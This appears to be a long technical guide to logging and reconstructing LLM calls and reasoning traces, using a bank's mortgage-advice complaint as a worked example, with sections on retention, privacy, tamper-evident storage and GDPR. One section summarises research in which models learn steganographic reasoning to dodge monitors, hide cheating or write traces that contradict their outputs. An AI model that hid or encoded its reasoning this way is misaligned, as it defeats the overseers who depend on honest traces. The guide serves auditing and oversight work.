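| Keep everything briefly, then thin it out | Questions about any call raised within the period, and later about the traces that remain | What the model wrote in an ordinary-looking call that someone questions later |
| Keep everything for the full term | What the model wrote in any call, and when a mistake first appeared | Why the model gave its answer, which a trace alone cannot establish |

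If the bank keeps only selected traces, the application must select them while it still has the text. A rule to save traces for all advice on affordability would have kept the trace of 3 March, but saving traces only after a complaint would have been too late. Keeping every trace for 30 days gives staff and automated checks time to flag a call, but in this case the period would have ended on 2 April, eight months before the customer complained.

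If the bank keeps only some of its traces, it should keep a random sample as well as the flagged ones. If an investigator found the words "assume small" in ten flagged traces, only the random sample would show whether the model wrote them just as often in unflagged calls.

### What a trace adds to an investigation

In a task with many steps, a trace can help engineers find where the work went wrong. Suppose a coding agent takes 40 steps to update a payments program and deletes the wrong database table at step 31. The tool records show the deletion but not why the agent chose that table. If the trace at step 12 contains "this looks like the test database", the engineers can start with what the agent had read by then. Without it, they would have to check whether the cause was a misleading file name, an ambiguous instruction or a fact lost when software shortened the context.

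As the hint experiments showed, a trace can also reveal that the model relied on something false that its answer does not mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes traces in which open-weight models reach the correct answer, often after hundreds of tokens, and then follow a misleading hint. The visible answer may contain an invented argument for the wrong option. One trace from GPT-OSS-120B includes a plan not to "explicitly state 'D is false'" in the answer.

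An agent's actions often do not show whether it misbehaved. If it deletes a log file, it might be freeing space or hiding a failed test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But an innocent-looking trace does not prove that the agent behaved well, especially since OpenAI found its newer GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor.

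### Personal data and secrets

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep personal data out of their reasoning when told to. It used 20 invented people, each with 26 facts such as age and health conditions, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant. For each of the 4,160 combinations of person, fact and task, a model had to decide whether to share the fact. The model was instructed to write placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning.

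The eight reasoning models mostly ignored this instruction. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one real value. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer. In most leaks, the model simply repeated the value it was asked about. For example, when asked about someone's age, it began by writing down the age.

Increasing the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the share of answers that leaked no private data by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of traces containing private data by about 12 points. A company that logs traces but checks only its replies would see an improvement while its logs became more sensitive.

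Later studies found similar problems. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put personal data in the prompts of six models and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leakage rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. They designed the step-by-step prompt to draw the data out and counted leaks in the answer too, so ordinary logs would probably contain less personal data. They also tested four kinds of filter, and none worked best for every model.

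Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, placed invented records for three people in a system prompt and told each model to discuss only the logged-in user's records. In 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, another person's data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

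Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*. They report that prompts greatly reduced personal data in the traces of the strongest models, and that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) did the same for weaker ones, with little loss of quality. The bank should therefore test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

A trace that repeats the customer's income creates a second copy in free text, which is harder to find and delete, even if it reveals little beyond what the bank already stores in the rendered prompt. Otroshi Shahreza found that most models reason in English and sometimes translate German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original words would miss the translated copies.

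Traces can also contain conclusions that appear nowhere else in the record. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studied agents that combine harmless-looking fragments from several tools, and found that some traces contained sensitive conclusions that the agents withheld from their final answers. A mortgage model might infer from a customer's payments to a clinic that she is ill. If the bank stores that trace, it has a record of an illness she never disclosed and may not have.

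Redacting the stored trace does not affect the reply, because the model has already written the reply. The bank could replace each value from the customer database with the name of its field. But her income appears in the template as €42,000 a year and in the earlier example's raw trace as "income €3,500", a monthly figure. A filter that searched for 42,000 would miss the monthly figure. If the filter removed every number, nobody could check the model's arithmetic.

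A trace can repeat confidential instructions as easily as personal data. When Otroshi Shahreza asked one model, Olmo 3 7B Think, questions unrelated to personal data, it still reproduced protected records from its system prompt in up to 32% of replies, counting the reasoning as part of the reply. The bank should therefore restrict access to traces at least as tightly as access to its system prompts.

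These experiments used personal records, but a coding agent that reads a settings file could copy a password or access key into its reasoning in the same way. Besides filtering traces for keys, a company can give agents keys that expire within minutes, so that a copy found later in the log no longer works.

### How people read a logged trace

A raw trace often includes ideas that the model drops. For the mortgage customer it might read: "Aged 58, so 83 when the loan ends. Policy passages don't mention age, ignore." In a dispute, her lawyer could cite the first sentence as proof that the bank held her age against her, and the bank could cite the second as proof that it didn't, but neither shows whether her age affected the answer.

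OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that raw traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect OpenAI's usual safety policies. It advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise traces before showing them to users, but this advice does not cover storage. Embarrassment is a poor reason to delete a trace, because a remark about age may be the first sign of a bias that the bank needs to test for. The bank will also find it easier to defend a deletion rule it set before the complaint than one it adopted afterwards.

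Traces can also influence the people who review them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups of 25 people each saw something different with the answer.

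| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for traces, which raised acceptance of correct answers but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

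The results still give reason to be wary of persuasive traces. When participants rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. On a narrower task in *LLM4Trust* (2026), however, model-written explanations improved accuracy by 29% among 20 volunteers who answered 12 questions about how far to trust something.

Unlike Palod's participants, a bank's investigator can check the trace against the prompt and the tool results. She should read those and write down a provisional view before opening the trace. The bank could also ask her to record the best arguments for and against the advice, since that format led to the fewest mistaken acceptances in the study.

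### When logged reasoning becomes training data

A company with thousands of logged traces may want to use them to improve its model. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score penalises bad reasoning, the model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, demonstrated this with simple tasks. Their reward had two parts:

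`reward = score for solving the task − penalty for banned words in the trace`

In one task, a small model had to multiply two numbers, and it kept multiplying as the researchers banned more ways of writing the operation. When they banned the asterisk, it wrote "times". When they banned "times" and several related words, it used the typesetting code for a multiplication dot. When they banned about 70 symbols and synonyms, it switched to a different character that looks like an asterisk.

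In another task, the model tracked a coin through a series of flips. After the researchers penalised "heads" and "tails", it learned to write "R" and "L" instead. To test whether the model relied on these letters, they started its reasoning with a fixed letter that often didn't match the coin. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance. In a third task, the model learned to disguise people's names and then did the same with names it had not seen in training.

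The monitor in these experiments only searched for banned text, and a person could have worked out the coin code in a minute. The same effect occurs with more capable monitors and worse behaviour. Skaf and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning one way of cheating on its tasks. The mentions disappeared from the trace, but the cheating continued.

Hiding the trace from the scoring software reduces this pressure but does not remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the answer depends on the text before it, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

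A badly designed reward can also make a model's reasoning trace inconsistent with its output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, told models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models wrote up to three times the limit, while their traces still discussed how to stay within it. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor that read the instructions and the trace flagged only 18% of the outputs that broke the task's intent. The monitor did not see the outputs, but a word count would have revealed which ones were too long. This is a good reason for investigators to compare each trace with its output.

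*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that the only rewards on reasoning that do this damage are those that conflict with what the model needs to write to do the task. In the coin task, for example, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence.

The leading laboratories now try to avoid scoring reasoning directly, with mixed success. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its gpt-oss models, but later found that it had accidentally let scoring software read the reasoning of some of its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

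Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeating this kind of mistake. It warns that future models could inherit misleading reasoning if Anthropic started their training with traces from the affected models. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on being able to monitor reasoning.

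A bank that trains its own copy of an open-weight model could easily make the same mistake, because scoring software that reads the whole inference record will also read R1. The bank should remove reasoning from any data it exports for scoring. When a trace reveals a fault, the bank should fix the fault rather than the wording of the trace. In the mortgage example, that means adding the customer's monthly debt payments to the template. If the bank penalised the words "assume small", the model might make the same assumption without writing it down.

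### Storage and sensitivity

Suppose that a company makes 100,000 model calls a day, each with 6,000 input tokens, 4,000 reasoning tokens and 500 output tokens. At 4 bytes a token, the text takes up:

```
Input:      100,000 × 6,000 × 4 bytes = 2.4 GB a day
Reasoning:  100,000 × 4,000 × 4 bytes = 1.6 GB a day
Output:     100,000 ×   500 × 4 bytes = 0.2 GB a day
Total:                                  4.2 GB a day
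```

The reasoning comes to about 584 GB a year. Seven years would take 4.1 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive before backups. Keeping each trace for only 30 days would reduce the stored total to 48 GB. For most advice and drafting systems, the space saved by discarding traces is too small to matter. Storage could become a constraint for long-running agents, however. If each call produced 400,000 reasoning tokens, the company would add 160 GB a day.

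As with saved prompts, sensitivity is a much bigger problem than storage. If half the traces contained personal data, as was typical in *Leaky Thoughts*, the company would store 50,000 such traces a day. A filter that missed 1% of them would let through 500 a day, or more than 180,000 a year. Staff couldn't check every trace by hand, because a 4,000-token trace takes about 12 minutes to read, and reading a full day's traces would take 20,000 hours.

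The company should therefore decide which traces are worth protecting and searching for years, not which ones it can afford to store.

### Choosing a policy for three systems

The table applies this to the mortgage assistant, NoteAssist (which drafts clinicians' visit notes), and a coding agent that a company uses on its own software. It assumes that all three write reasoning the company can capture. The 30-day period is a starting point that each company should adjust to how quickly people notice problems.

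| System | Suggested policy | Why | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage assistant | Keep traces for advice on suitability or affordability as long as the rest of the record. Keep none for general questions, such as opening hours. If the provider returns only a summary, keep that and the encrypted block. | Complaints can arrive many months later, and the application can recognise these questions when customers ask them. | Keep everything briefly if tests show that the application often misclassifies questions. |
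| Clinical-note drafter | Keep every trace for 30 days. After that, keep only those behind drafts that a clinician reported or substantially corrected, plus a small random sample. | Traces may contain diagnoses that the clinician rejected. The source material, the draft and the clinician's edits answer most later questions. | Keep traces longer if the system starts recommending tests or treatment. |
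| Internal coding agent | Keep every trace for the full term, with access keys removed and few people able to read them. | Tasks have many steps, and a security flaw or misconduct may stay hidden for months. The traces usually contain less personal data. | Keep traces for a shorter time if the agent works with live customer data. |

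## Storing records so that they can be trusted and lawfully kept

When the complaint arrives on 1 December, the bank will have held the record of 3 March for nearly nine months. The customer's lawyer may ask how the bank can show that no employee changed the interest rate or the reply in that time. The bank needs evidence beyond its own word. It also has to delete personal data from the same store, which is awkward because most methods that detect alterations also detect deletions.

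### A hash chain over three records

In a hash chain, each record depends on the one before it. When the store saves a record, it hashes the content together with the previous record's link, and the result becomes the new link:

`link(n) = hash(link(n − 1) + content(n))`

Here are three records from 3 March. The links are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas a common hash function produces 64.

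| Record | Content | Previous link | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy search returned version 7 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Rate lookup returned 3.9% | 3fa1 | 8c02 |
| 3 | Reply: "This loan is suitable for you" | 8c02 | d57e |

Suppose that on 2 December an employee changes the rate in record 2 to 3.4%. Anyone who recalculates record 2's link now gets 61b9 instead of 8c02, so the check fails. The employee could replace the stored link with 61b9, but record 3 would still contain 8c02 as its previous link. If the employee corrected that too, record 3's own link would come out as f430 instead of d57e. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every link from record 2 to the end of the chain.

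This is easy for someone who controls the store. At 50,000 calls a day, the bank would have added about 13.7 million records since 3 March. If each record is 2 kilobytes, they total 27 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in about half a minute, though reading and rewriting the records takes longer. The new chain would pass every internal check. Removing the newest records is even easier, because if someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match.

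If an employee rewrites the whole chain, its last link changes, but nobody will notice unless someone outside the employee's control has kept the original last link.

### Keeping evidence outside the bank

The bank could send its latest link every night to a timestamping authority, an independent organisation that adds the time and signs the result. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The authority receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the customers. If the bank has the signed link from the night of 3 March and someone rewrites the chain in December, the new chain will not match that link, and an honest authority won't sign a new link with an old date.

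An employee could still alter a record before that night's timestamp. Hourly timestamps would leave less time to do this, but they would not stop the bank itself from keeping two chains, one in which the assistant calls the loan suitable and one in which it advises against the loan. The bank could have both timestamped and later produce whichever suited it.

The application can also sign each record, which shows that the record came from the application and not from someone editing the store. This works only if the store's administrators can't use the private key. The bank can keep the key in hardware that signs records without releasing it, but an intruder who takes over the application can still have false records signed. Some systems replace the key at intervals and destroy the old one, so that someone who steals December's key can't use it to forge records from the previous March.

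A transparency log makes it harder to keep two versions. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates that someone else has obtained in the site's name. These logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

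```
A = hash(record 1)     B = hash(record 2)
C = hash(record 3)     D = hash(record 4)

E = hash(A + B)        F = hash(C + D)

root = hash(E + F)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the log's operator supplies the record and the hashes D and E. The person checking the proof hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get F, and combines E with F. If the result matches a root saved earlier, record 3 was in the tree. For 13.7 million records, the proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The bank could therefore prove to a regulator that the log contained the customer's record without revealing anyone else's.

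The operator can also produce a short proof that a later tree contains all the earlier records, unchanged and in the same order. If an auditor has kept the root from March, the bank can't change the March records and still produce this proof in December. Outsiders must also compare roots, because otherwise the bank could show one to the regulator and another to the auditor. To let them compare, the bank only needs to publish one root a day, and it can keep the records private.

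Ojewale and colleagues want entries to be tamper-evident or read-only across organisations, including in trails that link a model's provider to the company deploying it. If the bank and its provider each keep a timestamped record of a call, neither can change its record without contradicting the other's.

None of these methods can prove that a record was true when the application wrote it. If a bug saved the wrong interest rate on 3 March, the chain would protect the wrong rate. These methods also can't prove that the records are complete.

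### Finding missing records

A record that is never stored does not break the chain. If the application had failed to save the reply, the next customer's record would have followed the rate lookup, and every link would still have matched.

| Gap | How it happens | How the bank can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled telemetry | The monitoring system keeps one call in ten | Compare the number of stored calls with the gateway's count |
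| Truncated field | The prompt is 12 kilobytes, but the field holds only 8 | Save the prompt's original length and hash with the text |
| Dropped event | Logging software runs out of memory and discards records, or a crash wipes them | Look for missing numbers in the application's sequence |
| Failed write | The store does not reply, and the application ignores the error | Look for a "sent" entry without a "finished" entry |

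For the sequence to reveal missing records, the application must number each record before sending it. If the store numbers records as they arrive, a lost record leaves no gap. When several servers run the application, each needs its own sequence.

The bank should also compare its records with a count that someone else keeps. If the provider bills it for 50,000 calls on a day when the store saved 49,850, then 150 records (0.3%) are missing. Even a small gap matters because the missing records are rarely a random sample. An overloaded store loses records at the busiest times, and a size limit cuts the longest prompts, which often belong to the most complicated cases.

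When the bank finds a gap, it should add an entry explaining it, such as "Records 4412 to 4430 were lost at 14:20 because the store stopped responding." An investigator can then tell a known fault from a suspicious deletion.

### When the record can't be saved

If the store is down, the application can carry on and leave a gap in the record, or refuse to act until the store is working. Refusing makes most sense for an agent that moves money or submits loan applications, because the bank may be unable to undo the agent's actions or explain why it took them. Refusing also prevents an attacker from avoiding a trace simply by disabling the log first.

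However, every fault in the store then also stops the service. A store that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an attacker could shut down the service by overloading the store. Stopping would sometimes be dangerous. A hospital system that warns clinicians about abnormal test results should show the warning even if it can't record it. NoteAssist can safely stop, because the clinician can write the note by hand.

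The bank can avoid most of these refusals by giving the application a second place to write records, such as an encrypted file on its own server, and forwarding them later. If each place were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, both would be down for only about 32 seconds a year. The real figure would be higher because a faulty software release could disable both at once, but outages should still be rare enough for the bank to refuse consequential actions when neither is working.

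As with model calls, the application should write the first part of the record before it acts, but here it should also wait for the store to confirm the entry. If it then fails to save the result, an investigator still knows what to look for in the other system's records. For written advice, the bank could hold back the reply until the store has saved it, though the customer would then no longer see the text appear word by word.

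### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances. That right doesn't cover data that EU or national law requires a company to keep, or data it needs for legal claims. If the customer asked the bank in December to erase the March conversation, the bank could keep what it needed to answer her complaint, but it would struggle to justify keeping an old chat about opening hours.

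If the bank deleted record 2 from the chain above, the check would fail just as if someone had tampered with the record. The usual solution is to keep only a hash in the chain and store the content separately. The bank can then delete the content without breaking the chain, and add an entry recording when and under which rule it did so. It can still show that the record existed, but not what it contained.

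### Why a hash can still be personal data

Someone can recover a hashed identity number by guessing, just as they can recover the incomes and debts in a hashed prompt. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and a single modern graphics card can try them all in one second with common hash functions. This weakens the claim, which companies sometimes make, that data-protection law does not apply to a log that contains only hashes.

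Adding a random salt to each number before hashing does little to protect any one person's number if the company stores the salt beside the hash. The attacker includes the salt in every guess and still finds the number within a second. If each person has a different salt, the attacker has to search for each person separately, so finding a million people's numbers would take the same computer up to 12 days.

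*Introduction to the Hash Function as a Personal Data Pseudonymisation Technique* (2019), from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that hashing can carry a high risk that someone will identify the original message. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority and EDPS release guidance on hashing for data pseudonymization* describes one of its examples, in which an attacker who knows that the hashes come from a particular Spanish operator's phone numbers has far fewer numbers to try.

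In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued a detailed test for anonymous data in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Data that relates to a person is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying that person is insignificant in practice. The likelihood may be insignificant if identification is impossible, requires disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is against the law. One second of computing is clearly not disproportionate. A legal ban is not enough if there is evidence that people are likely to break it, and the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as a legal prohibition. Depending on the circumstances, a company may also have to consider rogue employees and cybercriminals.

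A hash can identify someone in the legal sense without being reversed. The EDPB defines identification as distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat that person differently. In one of its examples, an advertising company receives only pseudonyms from several websites but uses them to profile visitors and choose their adverts. If the bank's log contained the same hash on every record about a customer, someone could follow her from one conversation to the next without knowing her name.

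A keyed hash, which combines the data with a secret key, is much stronger because an outsider without the key can't test guesses. But the bank has the key, so the hashes are still personal data for the bank. Whether they are personal data for someone else depends on whether that party could reasonably identify people, as the CJEU held in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025. For a supplier that stores the log on the bank's behalf, however, the EDPB says it depends on whether the bank can identify people, so the supplier can't treat the hashes as anonymous merely because it has no key.

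The law on this point may change. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the European Commission put its own interpretation of the ruling into a proposed regulation and that the Council of the EU rejected this approach in February. But it is hard to imagine a version of the test that would treat the nine-digit hash as anonymous to someone who could reverse it in a second.

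### Keys, separate storage and deletion

The bank's log would normally contain pseudonymised data, meaning data that someone can attribute to a person only with additional information kept elsewhere. The EDPB (2025) adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 and was still gathering views on them that December, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Under the draft, deleting the additional information does not automatically make the remaining data anonymous. If the remaining fields describe a 58-year-old woman with a €205,000 mortgage in a small village, her neighbours may still recognise her.

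The closest official guidance on logs that nobody can edit is about blockchains, which are shared ledgers designed so that nobody can remove an entry. The EDPB adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the guidelines say that hashes without a key are insufficient and that companies should store keys or salts separately. They also say that deleting a decryption key has limits as a form of erasure.

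The table compares four ways for the bank to arrange its own log.

| Method | What an outsider with the log could do | What the bank deletes | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Test guesses | The content | A hash that still confirms a correct guess |
| Hash with one secret key for all records | Nothing without the key | The content | A hash that the bank can still test |
| Hash with a separate secret random value for each record | Nothing without that value | The content and its random value | A hash that nobody can realistically test |
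| Encrypted content with a separate key for each record | Nothing without the key | The key | Text that nobody can read, if the encryption holds and no copy of the key exists |

The bank would do best to combine the last two methods. It would store each record's random value inside the encrypted content and put only the hash in the chain. Destroying a record's encryption key would make the content and the random value unreadable in every copy, including old backups that are difficult to edit. The keys for 13.7 million records would take only about 440 megabytes. The bank must also delete all backups of a destroyed key, because anyone with a surviving copy could still decrypt the record.

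Using a separate key for each record, rather than one for each customer, lets the bank erase a customer's chat about opening hours while keeping her loan advice. The chain should also leave out her account number, which could identify her after the content is erased.

### Who may read the log

Ojewale and colleagues call for audit trails with clear permissions for legitimate access, but they do not want companies to make the trails too hard to review. At the bank, engineers who maintain the service need times, error codes and token counts, and can usually work without reading conversations. An investigator needs to read the conversations, but only those in her case. The software can require a case number and open only the matching records.

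Nobody should be able to both edit the application and delete its log. The bank should also give control of the encryption keys and the encrypted content to different people, so that one dishonest employee can't read everything. Exporting thousands of records should require a second person's approval.

The bank also has to record who opened each record, when and for which case. Otherwise, it could not tell whether an employee had looked up a neighbour's debts. These access records need the same protection against alteration, because an employee who misused the log would want to change them. The strictest limits should apply to reasoning traces, because of the inferences they can contain.

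### What the provider keeps

A bank that keeps no records of its own may find that the provider has no copy either. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the company's policy at that time for businesses that call its models from their own software. OpenAI removed inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. For customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, it did not log inputs or outputs at all. Customers could also have some data stored for longer so that their applications could reuse it.

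Under a 30-day rule, the provider would have deleted its log of the March call long before the complaint. The response identifier in the bank's record would then match nothing in the provider's logs. Even if the log survived, it would lack the bank's side of the exchange, and the provider might refuse to share it. A bank whose provider applies zero data retention has the only lasting record of its calls.

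If the bank tells a customer that it has erased a conversation, it needs to know how long the provider will keep its own copy and what could extend that period.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A lawsuit extended that period for many people in 2025. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations that might contain evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that its users had made choices about their data and that many privacy laws provide for deletion.

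Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would take such steps without an order, and that the publishers' evidence suggested a significant number of conversations had been deleted.

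The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, as well as businesses that called OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. In an objection filed on 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI described the order as "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI complied while it appealed, and said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data.

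The two sides later agreed to end the continuing duty. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains the publishers had identified. After the order ended, OpenAI might therefore still hold a chat that a user in the United States had deleted in June 2025, though it was no longer required to keep one deleted by a user in Germany.

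The agreement did not affect OpenAI's ordinary duties under Federal Rule 37(e), which allows courts to act when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had destroyed millions of chat histories (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*). OpenAI called the allegations false. In an August filing, it denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

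A company may also have to give saved logs to its opponent in a lawsuit. In a separate dispute, OpenAI offered the publishers a sample of 20 million chats, then proposed to hand over only those that keyword searches linked to their work. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected those interests enough. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*).

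The bank should therefore be able to suspend deletion for particular customers, dates or applications without stopping it for everyone. The suspension has to cover encryption keys as well as content. If the bank kept the encrypted record of 3 March for a court but let the software destroy the key on schedule, the record would be unreadable.

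## Reconstructing and explaining an output months later

On 1 December the bank should stop its software from deleting anything that bears on the complaint, before anyone tries to work out what happened. Its investigators can then take these steps in order:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Find the call.
3. Check that the record is complete and that nobody has changed it.
4. Rebuild what the model saw.
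5. Establish what ran.
6. Read the output and the steps that led to it.
7. List possible explanations.
8. Test them.
9. Write an account that separates recorded facts, inferences and unknowns.

A retirement date can change this order. If the provider plans to shut down the snapshot on 10 December, the engineers should run their tests in the first week and finish the other checks afterwards.

The rest of the mortgage example follows these steps. All its figures and test results are invented for illustration.

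### From the complaint to the prompt

The investigators suspend deletion of the customer's records and their encryption keys. They also suspend deletion of the material those records refer to, including old versions of the affordability policy, the search index's logs and the application package of 14 January. They ask the provider to keep whatever it still holds under the response identifier, and they work on a copy of the record.

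The customer remembers a chat in early March and has a screenshot. Her account shows two conversations that week, one of them about opening hours. The screenshot matches the displayed text saved at 14:12 on 3 March. Without the screenshot, the investigators would have to send her the saved text and ask whether she recognises it, to avoid explaining the wrong call.

Next they recalculate the hash chain up to the link the timestamping authority signed on the night of 3 March. They hash the saved prompt again, compare the result with H3, and look for gaps in the sequence numbers. All the hashes match, and no sequence numbers are missing.

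The rendered prompt contains the customer's income of €42,000, her debts of €9,500, the 3.9% rate and three passages from the affordability policy. According to the search record, the passages came from version 7 of the policy, through an index built on 27 February. The policy team's archive shows that version 8 replaced version 7 on 1 March. Version 7 allowed repayments of up to 35% of income before tax, while version 8 allows only 28%. Her repayment of €1,071 a month was about 31% of her income.

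The bank can now say that the advice was unacceptable under the policy in force that day, without having to explain how the model produced it.

To establish what ran, the investigators take the snapshot's name, the temperature and the feature flag from the record of the call, and list the settings marked "not sent" as unknown. They also check the deployment log. In the BankGPT scenario, Ojewale and colleagues ask whether anyone applied an emergency fix and who authorised it, which investigators could easily forget to check. Nobody applied an emergency fix here.

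They leave the reasoning summary until last. It describes the repayment and the debts as within policy but doesn't mention which version of the policy the model used, and nothing in the prompt indicated that a newer version existed. Someone who read the summary first might well have concluded that the advice was sound.

### Tests that change one input

The outdated policy is an obvious possible cause, but there are others. The prompt gave the customer's total debts without her monthly payments on them. The application had left out the passage on overtime. The model might also recommend this loan to almost anyone.

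The provider still serves the snapshot, so the engineers can test each explanation by changing only one input. They first confirm that the hashes of their unchanged prompts match the saved ones. Each run starts at the first model call, because that call also contained the policy, and the test software returns March's rate for every rate lookup. To compare with version 8, they replace the three passages with the same sections of the new policy.

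They run each prompt 50 times because identical calls can produce different replies. They alternate between prompts so that a change on the provider's servers would affect all of them. Before reading any replies, they write down what counts as a recommendation. The person who classifies the replies does not know which prompt produced each one.

| Prompt | Runs that recommended the loan |
|---|---|
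| Unchanged, with version 7 of the policy | 46 of 50 |
| Version 8 instead of version 7 | 5 of 50 |
| Monthly debt payments of €190 added | 44 of 50 |
| Overtime passage added | 45 of 50 |
| Income of €30,000 instead of €42,000 | 3 of 50 |
| Date changed to 4 March | 47 of 50 |

The last row is a control. If a trivial edit had also changed the advice, the engineers could not have attributed the fall in the second row to the content of the policy. The income test shows that the model does not recommend the loan to everyone. At €30,000 a year, the repayment would be 43% of her income, which is too high even under version 7. This test also gives the bank the kind of comparison the CJEU suggested could be enough to explain a credit profile.

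Replacing the policy reduced recommendations from 92% to 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 66 to 89 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The engineers changed only the policy passages, so this is strong evidence that the old policy makes this snapshot much more likely to recommend the loan to this customer.

It does not prove that the old policy determined the reply she read. The model recommended the loan in five runs even with the current policy, and her reply might have been one of those cases. The engineers can estimate how likely that is. Out of every 100 replies, 92 recommend the loan with version 7 and 10 with version 8. Even if all 10 would have recommended it under either version, the old policy made the difference in the other 82 of the 92:

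`(0.92 − 0.10) / 0.92 = 0.89`

So the old policy was decisive in at least 89% of recommendations like hers, though the small number of runs makes that figure uncertain by several points. The estimate also assumes that the service behaves in December as it did in March. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they could not show whether the policy was decisive in her own case.

Changing one input at a time can also miss causes that work together. The missing debt payments made little difference with version 7, but they might account for some of the five recommendations with version 8. To find out, the engineers would have to change both inputs at once.

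### If the provider had retired the snapshot

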